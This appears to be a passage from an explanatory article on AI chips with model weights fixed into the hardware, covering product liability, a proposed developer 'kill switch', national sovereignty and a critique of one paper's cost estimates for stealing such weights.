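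Sellers also have a financial reason to avoid faults they can't correct. The EU's new rules on strict product liability start on 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under strict liability, people harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A company that sold a million chips with the same defect could face claims for years.

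Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that lawmakers in the United States have proposed a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down their models. A chip could have such a switch if it needed monthly permission from the developer to keep working. That would make a recall much easier to enforce, but a country that bought chips to become independent of foreign companies would depend on one again.

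### An unchanged model

Some customers would see the lack of updates as an advantage. A hospital that has spent months testing a model has good reason to want it unchanged next year. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the April 2025 update in advance and that its release notes gave too little detail about such changes.

A customer doesn't need a weight-fixed chip for this if the weights are openly available, because it can keep a copy, run it on its own GPUs and never replace it. The chip is useful when a developer won't share the weights but will sell hardware that contains them.

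The suspension of Fable 5 made that possibility more attractive outside the United States. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy found it striking that a foreign government could order a model shut down overnight for European companies. A chip with Fable built in would have kept running in a European data centre. But the US government regarded foreign access as a security risk, so it would probably have refused to let Anthropic export the chip.

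Li recommends built-in models for products that need an update only every year or two, such as tools for medical diagnosis or legal documents. Li concedes that developers release new models faster than that, citing Llama 3.1, which came out within about three months of Llama 3. Medical diagnosis is also a risky choice, because if a built-in model misreads one kind of scan and an adapter can't fix it, every hospital with that chip has the problem until it buys a new chip.

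### How hard the weights are to steal

Developers of closed models might be more willing to sell a chip than a file because the weights are harder to copy from a chip. Li claims that building the weights into the wiring raises the cost of stealing them 25-fold, from $2,000 to more than $50,000. Other figures in the paper don't support the 25-fold figure. In the detailed analysis, copying weights from a GPU takes less than an hour and requires no special equipment, and in a chart, it costs $1,000.

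For the chip, Li expects three to six months of work by specialists with laboratory equipment that rents for $5,000 to $10,000 a day. Renting it for the whole period would cost between:

90 days × $5,000 = $450,000

180 days × $10,000 = $1.8 million

The $50,000 would pay for only five to ten days. Elsewhere in the paper, Li puts the increase at 50 to 500 times, so the true factor could be much higher than 25. Nobody has tested it on a chip with billions of weights.

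Copying from a GPU is also cheap only for someone who already has access to the machine. Developers guard the weights of their best models, and breaking into a data centre may be harder than examining a chip. Selling a closed model on chips would protect it better than selling the file, but probably less well than keeping it in a guarded data centre. For a rival company or a government, even $1.8 million would be a small price for a model that cost $1 billion to train. Li agrees that frontier models would need additional protection.

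There may also be cheaper ways to steal the weights. Li warns that fixed weights cause repeatable patterns in a chip's power consumption, from which an attacker might work out the weights. Defences against this would add 10–20% to the chip's area and power. The chip designer and the factory would also have the weights, because the weights are part of the pattern on the masks. Thieves would need to succeed only once, because they would then have an ordinary file that they could copy, retrain and run on GPUs.
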